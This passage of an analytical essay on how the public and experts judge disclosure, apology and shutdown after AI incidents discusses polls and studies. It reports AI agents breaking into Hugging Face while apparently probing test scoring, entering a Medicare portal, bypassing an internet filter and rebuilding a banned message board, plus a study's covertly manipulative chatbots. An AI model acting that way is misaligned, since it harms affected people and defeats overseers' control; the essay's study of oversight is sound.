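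The reputational argument for silence depends on the secret lasting. If being found out would harm the firm twice as much as owning up, silence does less expected harm only when the chance of being found out is below one half. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, says that cybersecurity failures tend to become public eventually. He adds that when the law doesn't require an announcement, people may hear of a breach only through a notice that their information is on the dark web. In the same article, a representative of the Future Society argues that a well-designed reporting system lowers a company's legal risk, because taking part gives it evidence that it acted reasonably. Both argue for openness, but neither cites data on how people react to it.

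### Asking people directly

The MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) includes some of the most direct questions about reporting. It covered 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts between 23 June and 1 July. State officials were considering new AI laws, and the pollsters asked whether voters supported a list of duties for big AI companies.

| Duty | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Oppose |
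|---|---|---|---|
| Report urgent problems within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 79% | 12% | 5% |
| Protect employees who report serious safety problems from retaliation | 74% | 14% | 6% |
| Tell the state's Attorney General about serious safety problems within 15 days of finding them | 68% | 18% | 7% |
| Publicly explain how they handle major risks | 66% | 20% | 8% |
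| Pay up to $1 million for each violation of the state's AI safety laws | 56% | 21% | 11% |

Voters clearly want companies to report serious problems, and quickly. Strong support was 11 percentage points higher for the 24-hour rule than for the 15-day rule. But the 24-hour question also described people about to die, so the difference doesn't show that people find 15 days too slow. To learn how much speed alone matters, pollsters would have to offer different deadlines for the same incident.

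The survey offers less evidence about whom voters want told. The 15-day question specified reporting to the Attorney General, while the 24-hour question specified no recipient. The public explanation in the fourth row concerns a company's general approach to risk, so a company could provide it without disclosing any incident. Voters may well want victims and the public to hear about incidents too, but they were not asked. The high support for protecting employees suggests that voters want the news to get out even when the employer would rather keep it quiet.

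Another question in the survey covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, large-scale cyberattacks, and other events that could cause mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The pollsters combined safety plans, incident reports and penalties for such risks into one proposal, which 75% supported and 12% were unsure about. Forty deleted contracts would fall far below that threshold, so the office manager can't infer from this support what her clients expect.

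Support is probably less firm than the figures suggest. Voters heard what companies would have to do, but not what it would cost or what could go wrong, such as a false alarm. Only 13% had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the state's plans, so many were giving a first impression. Anthropic, an AI developer that such rules could apply to, sponsored the survey. A sponsor can influence which questions a survey includes, but that alone seems unlikely to produce majorities this large.

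Support for openness is just as broad nationally. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 US adults surveyed on 18–19 June wanted the law to make AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 11% were opposed. Among those aged 65 and over, 63% were strongly in favour, compared with 47% of those under 30. This question does specify the public as the audience. But a safety test is controlled and usually happens before anyone has been harmed, and a company may find it much easier to publish a poor test result than to admit that its system has damaged somebody's property.

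### Distrust after a summer of incidents

Both of those surveys took place before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Two national polls measured opinion afterwards, in late September, but neither was reported to include a question about disclosing incidents.

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% disagreed. Over half (55%) thought slowing down development would be a good thing, and 13% thought it would be a bad thing. Most also thought federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards.

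Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports on a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 US adults, conducted on 24–27 September. In the poll, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 81% put safety before innovation. A large majority wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed the technology down.

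Most people probably do not want AI companies alone to decide what the public hears about their failures. The earlier Verasight survey also suggests this, since 49% wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over safety and only 16% would leave it to the companies.

Distrust doesn't necessarily make people want more announcements, though. Someone who thinks a company's leaders are dishonest may expect them to give a flattering account of any incident, and may prefer an outside inspector with access to the logs. Independent standards also don't guarantee disclosure, because an assessor can fail a system and tell only the company and a regulator. That might satisfy someone who wants outside checks, but not someone who believes the public has a right to know.

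### Two break-ins and two kinds of delay

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and outside investigators published fuller reports on 26 August.

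In the other case, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

People can be angry about what the agent did, how long the company took to notice, or how long it then took to tell anyone. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took one to three months to notice, depending on the exact dates, and another 10 to 40 days to report. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could not have reported the incident before 20 July because it didn't know about it. Anyone who resents its silence before then is objecting to poor monitoring, and a rule requiring prompt reports would not have helped. A deadline that starts when a company finds a problem, like the 15 days proposed in Massachusetts, limits only the delay between noticing and reporting. OpenAI's Medicare report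 would have met that deadline if the company learned of the entry on 26 August or later.

Hugging Face made its announcement publicly, whereas OpenAI reported the Medicare incident to a government. Telling a government lets it protect a public service, but patients who use the portal might feel that somebody should have told them too.

Neither case is a good test of public opinion, because published polls have not separated these complaints. In the Reuters/Ipsos series reported by The Straits Times, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise could be chance. If the rise is real, it could also reflect other news, including an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the danger of human extinction. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh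 Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI specifically over the break-in, but one senator's decision is a poor guide to what the public is angry about.

Researchers in crisis communication call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation admits a failure before anyone else reveals it. Their experiments have generally found that organisations seem more credible when they do this than when others break the news. Hugging Face had already announced that it had been attacked, but OpenAI could still be the first to say whose agents were responsible. The effect might also be weaker for AI developers, because a company that lost control of its own system would be admitting to something many people fear, and three quarters of its audience may already distrust its leaders.

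### Learning that a chatbot had a hidden aim

Researchers can more easily study in the laboratory how people judge a machine once they learn what it was doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 US adults asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice, such as whether to invest. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards something harmful, such as taking high financial risks, and never to reveal this.

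About half of the participants (238) received warnings. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without warnings. At the end, everyone learned about the chatbot's hidden aim.

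Before that final reveal, people who had seen the warnings trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (3.5 against 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) and thought its advice more biased (5.6 against 4.3). They also rated it considerably less ethical (*d* = 0.85) and somewhat less capable (*d* = 0.52). On average, their belief about the topic moved only 3.3 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot was pushing, compared with 15.3 points for people who had not seen the warnings. This is good evidence that warning people while they can still use the information helps protect them.

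The final reveal allows a rough comparison of early and late disclosure. Both groups thought worse of the advice after it, and those hearing about the manipulation for the first time lowered their ratings more sharply on three of the five questions. Yet they still rated the advice more favourably than the people who had been warned during the conversation, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. Perhaps advice that people have already accepted keeps some of its appeal even after they discover the motive behind it. But the warned group had also seen the manipulation pointed out phrase by phrase, so they received more information as well as receiving it earlier.

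Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups, and the belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had been warned. This doesn't contradict the findings on stealing thunder, because neither the chatbot nor its operator admitted anything. The warnings came from a separate tool, which is closer to exposure by a journalist than to an admission.

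Participants' feelings about the secrecy itself are harder to determine. In an earlier experiment with 1,035 people in the US and UK, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026, *The Hidden Puppet Master*) revealed the chatbot's aim and then asked participants whether it was morally wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their analysis focuses on how much participants' beliefs changed. Smith and colleagues asked the same moral question but chose not to report the answers.

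Even if the answers were available, they would not show whether people object to the secrecy, because the question is about the aim and not about hiding it. Someone can strongly agree that it is wrong to push people into risky investments and still not care whether the chatbot admitted to it. The earlier experiment could help, because Shen and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot whose hidden aim was good for the user, such as encouraging independence. If people resent a kind aim once they discover that the chatbot hid it, they must object to the secrecy, because there is little else to object to.

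Both chatbots manipulated people, which breaks accepted norms, but they did so because the researchers told them to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond their task, and their operator had to discover this for itself. Manipulation was hard to identify reliably even in the laboratory. Two of the researchers in the study by Smith and colleagues labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model given the same job hardly agreed with them. The warnings worked because the researchers could read the chatbot's plan for each reply. An operator without that access might have little reliable information to disclose.

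### What people want to hear in an apology

People who want the truth about an incident also care how they hear it. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 online participants conversations in which a chatbot makes a mistake, a user, Alice, points it out, and the chatbot apologises and corrects it. The mistake was a wrong reservation time, an invented academic reference, or a suggestion that Alice become a nurse or teacher, apparently because she was a girl. Participants repeatedly chose between two apologies, drawn from three types: a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of what had gone wrong, and an expression of concern about the effect on Alice.

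Overall, people preferred the explanation to the expression of concern and liked the bare apology least. They preferred the explanation most clearly for the wrong reservation time. After the biased career advice, they preferred the expression of concern, and the explanation did no better than the bare apology. For the invented reference, they had no reliable preference.

Just over half of those who chose the explanation said they valued being told what had happened, and about 7% said it helped them to use the chatbot better in future. Those who chose the expression of concern most often said that it recognised the effect of the error (26%) or sounded sincere and warm (25%). Among people who rejected the explanation, 12% thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. In the career case, the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants saw this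 as avoiding responsibility.

This suggests that clients will welcome a firm's explanation of the cause as long as it doesn't sound like an excuse. "The agent had permission to delete the folder, and we gave it that permission" explains the loss and accepts responsibility for it, while "The AI malfunctioned" does neither. But in earlier research that Ashktorab and colleagues review, human-like agents restored trust better when they attributed an error to themselves, while machine-like agents did better when they attributed it to outside circumstances. How people picture a system may therefore affect which explanation they find acceptable.

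The results are mixed on whether the emotional apology appeals mainly to people who think chatbots have minds. People who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots favoured it, but so did people who thought chatbots had less agency. The researchers suggest that a considerate tone may make up for the lack of a mind.

The chatbot in these conversations never disclosed a mistake before Alice caught it, so participants judged only apologies made after discovery and could not say whether the chatbot should have spoken up earlier. The stakes were also low, and every apology came with a successful correction. Many participants did not consider the biased advice serious, and 40% of their comments treated it as a minor error. Clients who have permanently lost a contract may care much less about how an apology is worded.

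### When a quiet shutdown replaces telling anyone

The firm could delete the agent overnight, restore whatever it can from backups and say nothing. That would stop this copy of the agent from deleting more files, but it wouldn't help clients whose contracts are gone or other firms that use the same agent, and it might destroy the logs that show what happened. People should find the quiet shutdown acceptable if they judge an incident only by whether the danger is over, but not if they care about warning, accountability or a right to know.

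The Verasight survey asked about stopping AI systems and disclosing their test results separately, which offers a limited way to see whether the same people support both. It found that 89% wanted companies to publish test results and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Because these percentages add up to 169, at least 69% of respondents must have supported both measures. Between 9% and 20% wanted the results published without supporting the power to block, and at most 11% wanted the power to block without supporting publication.

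Most people therefore seem to want both disclosure and restraint, and those who want only one are at least as likely to choose disclosure. But blocking a release is only loosely comparable to stopping an agent that is already at work. The government blocks a release before the system reaches the public, while the decision to stop a working agent is usually up to its operator and may be expensive. The survey also did not include a trade-off, such as a promise to shut a system down at once in return for keeping the incident private. Some people who support both measures in principle might accept that if publicity would help imitators.

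In real incidents, shutdown and disclosure tend to happen together, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. OpenAI paused some of its training in the weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. A person who felt reassured by the end of August might have been responding to the pause, the published reports or both.

Telling people about an AI's misbehaviour can also take the place of stopping it. Smith and colleagues worry that their warnings might act as a "protective honeypot", in which users feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot that is still trying to manipulate them. Warned participants carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5%. They had to send at least seven messages to complete the study, so they could not walk away. Clients who receive an honest letter about the deleted contracts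 are in a similar position if the firm leaves the agent running with the same permissions, because they know about the danger but only the firm can remove it.

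## Do experts judge differently from the public?

The people who can stop an agent that has deleted files are usually managers and engineers, some of whom know far more about AI than the clients it has harmed. No published study seems to have compared how AI experts and the public respond to the same story about a misbehaving AI when asked whether to stop it or whom to tell. The closest studies compare the two groups' views on AI that can feel, particular uses of AI, or regulation. They can suggest where the groups might disagree about a misbehaving agent, but not by how much.

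An engineer and a client could disagree about what to do with the office agent even if they had the same values. The engineer may know that a reset would erase the logs, or that every copy of the agent has the same fault, and so prefer to pause all the copies. The client, who doesn't know this, might ask the firm to delete only the agent that lost the contracts. If he changes his mind once he hears the facts, their disagreement was only about how the software works.

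### A project that might create suffering

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The AI researchers had all published at a leading machine-learning conference or in a leading journal in 2022. Most questions were about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel things such as pleasure and pain from its own point of view.

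In one part of the survey, participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Each participant read one of three versions, which gave different information about safeguards against the model having painful experiences. Participants rated their support for the project from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

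| What the text said about safeguards | Researchers' average support | Public's average support | Researchers opposed | Public opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.04 | 20% | 34% |
| The company had none | -0.60 | -0.70 | 56% | 60% |
| The company had them | 0.54 | 0.25 | 18% | 30% |

Researchers were clearly more favourable than the public when the text did not mention safeguards. When it said there were no safeguards, the two groups differed by only 0.10 points, a gap that a rough calculation from the published figures suggests could easily be due to chance. Researchers' support fell further than the public's (1.12 points against 0.74), mainly because it started higher.

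Researchers also gave nearly the same answer whether they read nothing about safeguards or read that safeguards existed. Perhaps they assume that a company takes precautions unless they hear otherwise. If they also assume this when judging misbehaviour, experts and the public would disagree most about an agent in the first days after an incident, when nobody knows what went wrong, and least once an inquiry has found that the company had no controls. This is only a guess, because the survey had no question about what participants had assumed.

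The imagined model is also very different from the office agent. It had done nothing wrong, and the safeguards were meant to protect the model rather than the people around it. People could oppose the project without wanting to switch the model off. Someone who thinks the company should never have created a model that can suffer might be especially unwilling to delete it.

Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so those who took part probably did not do so because of a special interest in machine consciousness. The researchers came from several countries, including China and Israel, while the public sample was entirely American, so some of the gap may reflect nationality rather than expertise.

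### Do experts see less of a mind in AI?

*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, a 2024 position paper, argues that experts, despite knowing how a language model works, are under the same pressure to anthropomorphise it as everyone else, because they can always use their own experience as a template for making sense of a machine's behaviour. The argument rests on psychological theory, but some of the answers Dreksler and colleagues collected are relevant to it.

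Participants chose the earliest date at which they thought an AI system was more likely than not to have various mental capacities. They also rated how much each capacity helps to make a being deserve moral consideration, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Capacity | AI already had it in 2024: researchers | AI already had it in 2024: public | Moral weight: researchers | Moral weight: public |
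|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 59% | 1.58 | 2.35 |
| Perception and awareness | 41% | 25% | 1.92 | 2.67 |
| Motivation and action | 26% | 14% | 2.21 | 2.45 |
| Pleasure and pain | 11% | 6% | 2.93 | 2.76 |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 2.96 | 2.80 |

Researchers were nearly twice as likely as the public to say that AI already had motivation and could act on it, which is close to what psychologists call agency. Expertise evidently does not just reduce how much mind people see in AI. Few people in either group thought that AI already had feelings.

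The groups differed more on how much these capacities matter morally. Researchers gave most weight to the capacity to feel and little to intelligence, while the public gave considerable weight to both. An expert might therefore recognise that the office agent plans well without seeing that as a reason to protect it, whereas a client might hesitate to delete it because it is so clever.

The public also seems more likely than researchers to infer feelings from ability. When asked what an AI would need to do a job as well as a skilled human, 68% of the public said an AI therapist would need subjective experience, compared with 43% of researchers. For a fair judge, the figures were 61% and 33%. As agents take on more demanding work, lay people may start attributing feelings to them sooner than experts do.

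Two other questions are slightly more relevant to shutdown and blame. Asked about an AI that they were confident had subjective experience, 49% of the public and 35% of researchers thought it should have "computing rights". These rights included access to energy, which a permanent switch-off would remove, but also updates and self-development, so it is unclear which of them people were endorsing. More of the public (59%) than researchers (46%) also thought that such an AI would be more dangerous to humanity than one without subjective experience. The public was therefore more generous towards the AI and more afraid of it. Corion's readers reacted similarly when they learned that it could decide for itself.

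The groups hardly differed on accountability, with 77% of the public and 74% of researchers agreeing that an AI with subjective experience should be held accountable for its actions. Researchers are apparently no more inclined than other people to dismiss the idea of blaming such an AI. But holding an AI accountable could mean switching it off, retraining it or only making it explain itself.

### Using AI and regulating it

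A larger survey compared experts and the public on AI that was already in use or close to it. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students in April and May 2021. The students, who counted as experts in the study, had just finished a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech, and more than nine in ten had worked in computing or another technical field. Both groups gave their views on AI in general and on six applications, including medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, predictive policing and weapons.

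The experts supported using AI more than the public did, but they were no more supportive of regulating it. Among all participants, those who expected AI to benefit them or society were more willing to see it used, but this expectation did not affect their views on how it should be governed. If the same is true of misbehaviour, a manager who relies on the office agent may resist switching it off but still accept a rule that makes her report what it did, because she could report it without losing the benefit she gets from the agent.

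The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues were also less keen on restrictions than the public, though the questions concerned AI with subjective experience. Among the researchers, 41% wanted governments to regulate such AI immediately, compared with 66% of the public, and 17% thought developers should never build it, compared with 41% of the public. Most researchers (68%) still wanted developers to introduce safeguards now, as did 85% of the public.

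However, the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that the public and experts differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions for AI, but both wanted more personal control over it and worried about too little regulation. Experts can worry about lax rules in general and still reject a particular rule, which would explain why the surveys seem to conflict. The surveys also took place years apart and counted different people as experts, from students who had passed one AI course to researchers who had published at a leading conference. The 2021 survey predates ChatGPT, so few of its participants can have had their own AI agent to keep or switch off.

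### What the public knows about deception and shutdown

A client who does not know that AI systems can give misleading reports may see no reason to stop an agent that has given one. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested knowledge of AI's abilities among 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the survey. Participants judged whether AI could already do various things or when it would be able to. Just under half gave the answer scored as correct when asked about AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer did when asked about its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown.

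These two answers are harder to mark than most because researchers dispute what counts as deception or resistance to shutdown in an AI. Someone who had followed that debate might have given the "wrong" answer for good reasons. Most participants probably had not followed it, so a low score from them more likely reflects unfamiliarity.

Bryson Gillette divided participants into three groups by how many of 16 questions they answered correctly. High scorers were the most cautious. When asked about AI that could match human experts at a wide range of tasks, 71% of them said it should never be developed, or only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe, compared with 58% of moderate scorers and 45% of low scorers. High scorers were also the most likely to count loss of control as a good reason not to build superhuman AI (77%, against 52% of low scorers).

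People who claimed expertise or worked with AI leaned the other way. 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, compared with 39% of low scorers on the test. Self-ratings were a poor guide to scores, since 80% of high scorers described their knowledge as only basic or working.

The AI workers' answers are hard to interpret because heavily regulated development was even more popular with them than unrestricted development. Some must have supported both. They may have been agreeing with whatever sounded reasonable, or wanted strict rules for some systems and none for others. The general sample of 2,000 people also probably included few AI workers.

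### Knowledge, interest or personality?

In the Bryson Gillette survey, the people who knew most about AI's abilities were the most worried about it. That counts against knowledge as the main reason why experts are more favourable to AI than the public. But the survey's knowledge test may exaggerate the link between knowledge and worry, because it gave some points for believing that AI can already deceive and resist shutdown. People who already feared AI would have been more likely to believe both, whatever they knew about it.

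Professional interest fits the results for AI workers better. Their income and standing depend on the technology, so a rule that stops it could threaten both. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues review research on other technologies, which has found that experts are especially tolerant of risks from technology in their own field. But people also choose their field, and someone who was never much afraid of machines is more likely to train as an AI engineer. A survey taken once cannot show whether working in AI changed people's attitudes or they held those attitudes already.

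Personality and values could explain part of the gap between experts and the public. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people's attitudes to AI depended on their general aversion to risk, their scepticism about technology, and their views on individual responsibility and social equality. In their statistical model, they assumed that these traits and values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse. This is plausible for a lifelong dislike of risk but less certain for scepticism about technology, which a bad experience with AI might well increase.

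In the Zagreb experiment, people who were keener on analysing how things work were slightly more willing to deactivate the home robot. One might expect engineers to have this trait, but even if experts scored a full standard deviation higher on it than the public, they would be only about 0.13 standard deviations more willing to deactivate the robot. That difference is far too small to notice when talking to any one engineer.

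Gender may also explain part of any gap between experts and the public. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64% of those who favoured developing expert-level AI quickly or through normal business processes were men, and AI professionals are overwhelmingly male, according to earlier research cited by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to compare experts with lay people of the same gender, age and education.

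### When developers had to decide

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies had to decide whether to stop some of their own systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI did not start its largest planned run until 28 August. Reuters had reported earlier that month that the company was also pausing internal work on the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra wherever the work did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities had reached the "critical" level.

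A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any operation in which they used tools, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

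On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Of all these decisions, this is the closest to a judgement about the office agent, because the reported reason was that the system broke its instructions.

Anthropic made a similar decision after its models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls decisions at AI companies, reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations and found three such incidents, and later a fourth. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused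 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

All the reported reasons are practical ones, about security, safeguards and systems that exceeded their limits. The people who decided may also have felt fear or guilt, but a company has little reason to mention either in an announcement. Individual employees spoke more personally. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but stayed at the company.

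These decisions are also much milder than the word "shutdown" suggests. A training pause leaves the model intact, and a company that shelves a release can keep using the model internally. None of the reports describes anyone permanently deleting a model. But smaller measures had not always worked. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had been using without permission, and that the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. OpenAI's engineers may have found a wider pause reasonable partly because they had seen a smaller measure fail, an experience survey participants lack.

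The law can force a decision that experts would not have made. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June followed a government directive, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's staff considered them dangerous. The September pause was voluntary as far as is known, but it came at a time of legal pressure. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. A company under investigation might pause on its lawyers' advice even if its engineers thought the danger was small.

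Commercial interest mostly discourages AI laboratories from pausing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic changed its policy in February so that it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

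A purely practical judge stops a machine when the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping, so the decision depends on whose harm the judge counts. If a pause costs a company 40 and the harm would amount to 1,000, someone who counts all of the harm would pause when its probability exceeds 4%. A company that counts only the 100 it would bear itself would not pause until the probability exceeds 40%. If lawsuits and investigations raised its share to 500, the threshold would fall to 8%. With the same estimate of 10% from its engineers, the company would therefore carry on if it bore 100 of the harm and pause if it bore 500.

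Survey participants lose nothing by recommending a pause, so they can support one at any level of danger. This could make the public look more cautious than developers, even if the two groups agreed about everything else.

It is also unclear whose judgement a company's decision represents. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the technical ability to stop a system and the authority to decide that it should be stopped. They want laboratories to name the person who holds that authority and to record who challenged each decision before it was made. Without such records, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's engineers asked for the pauses or its executives ordered them over the engineers' objections.
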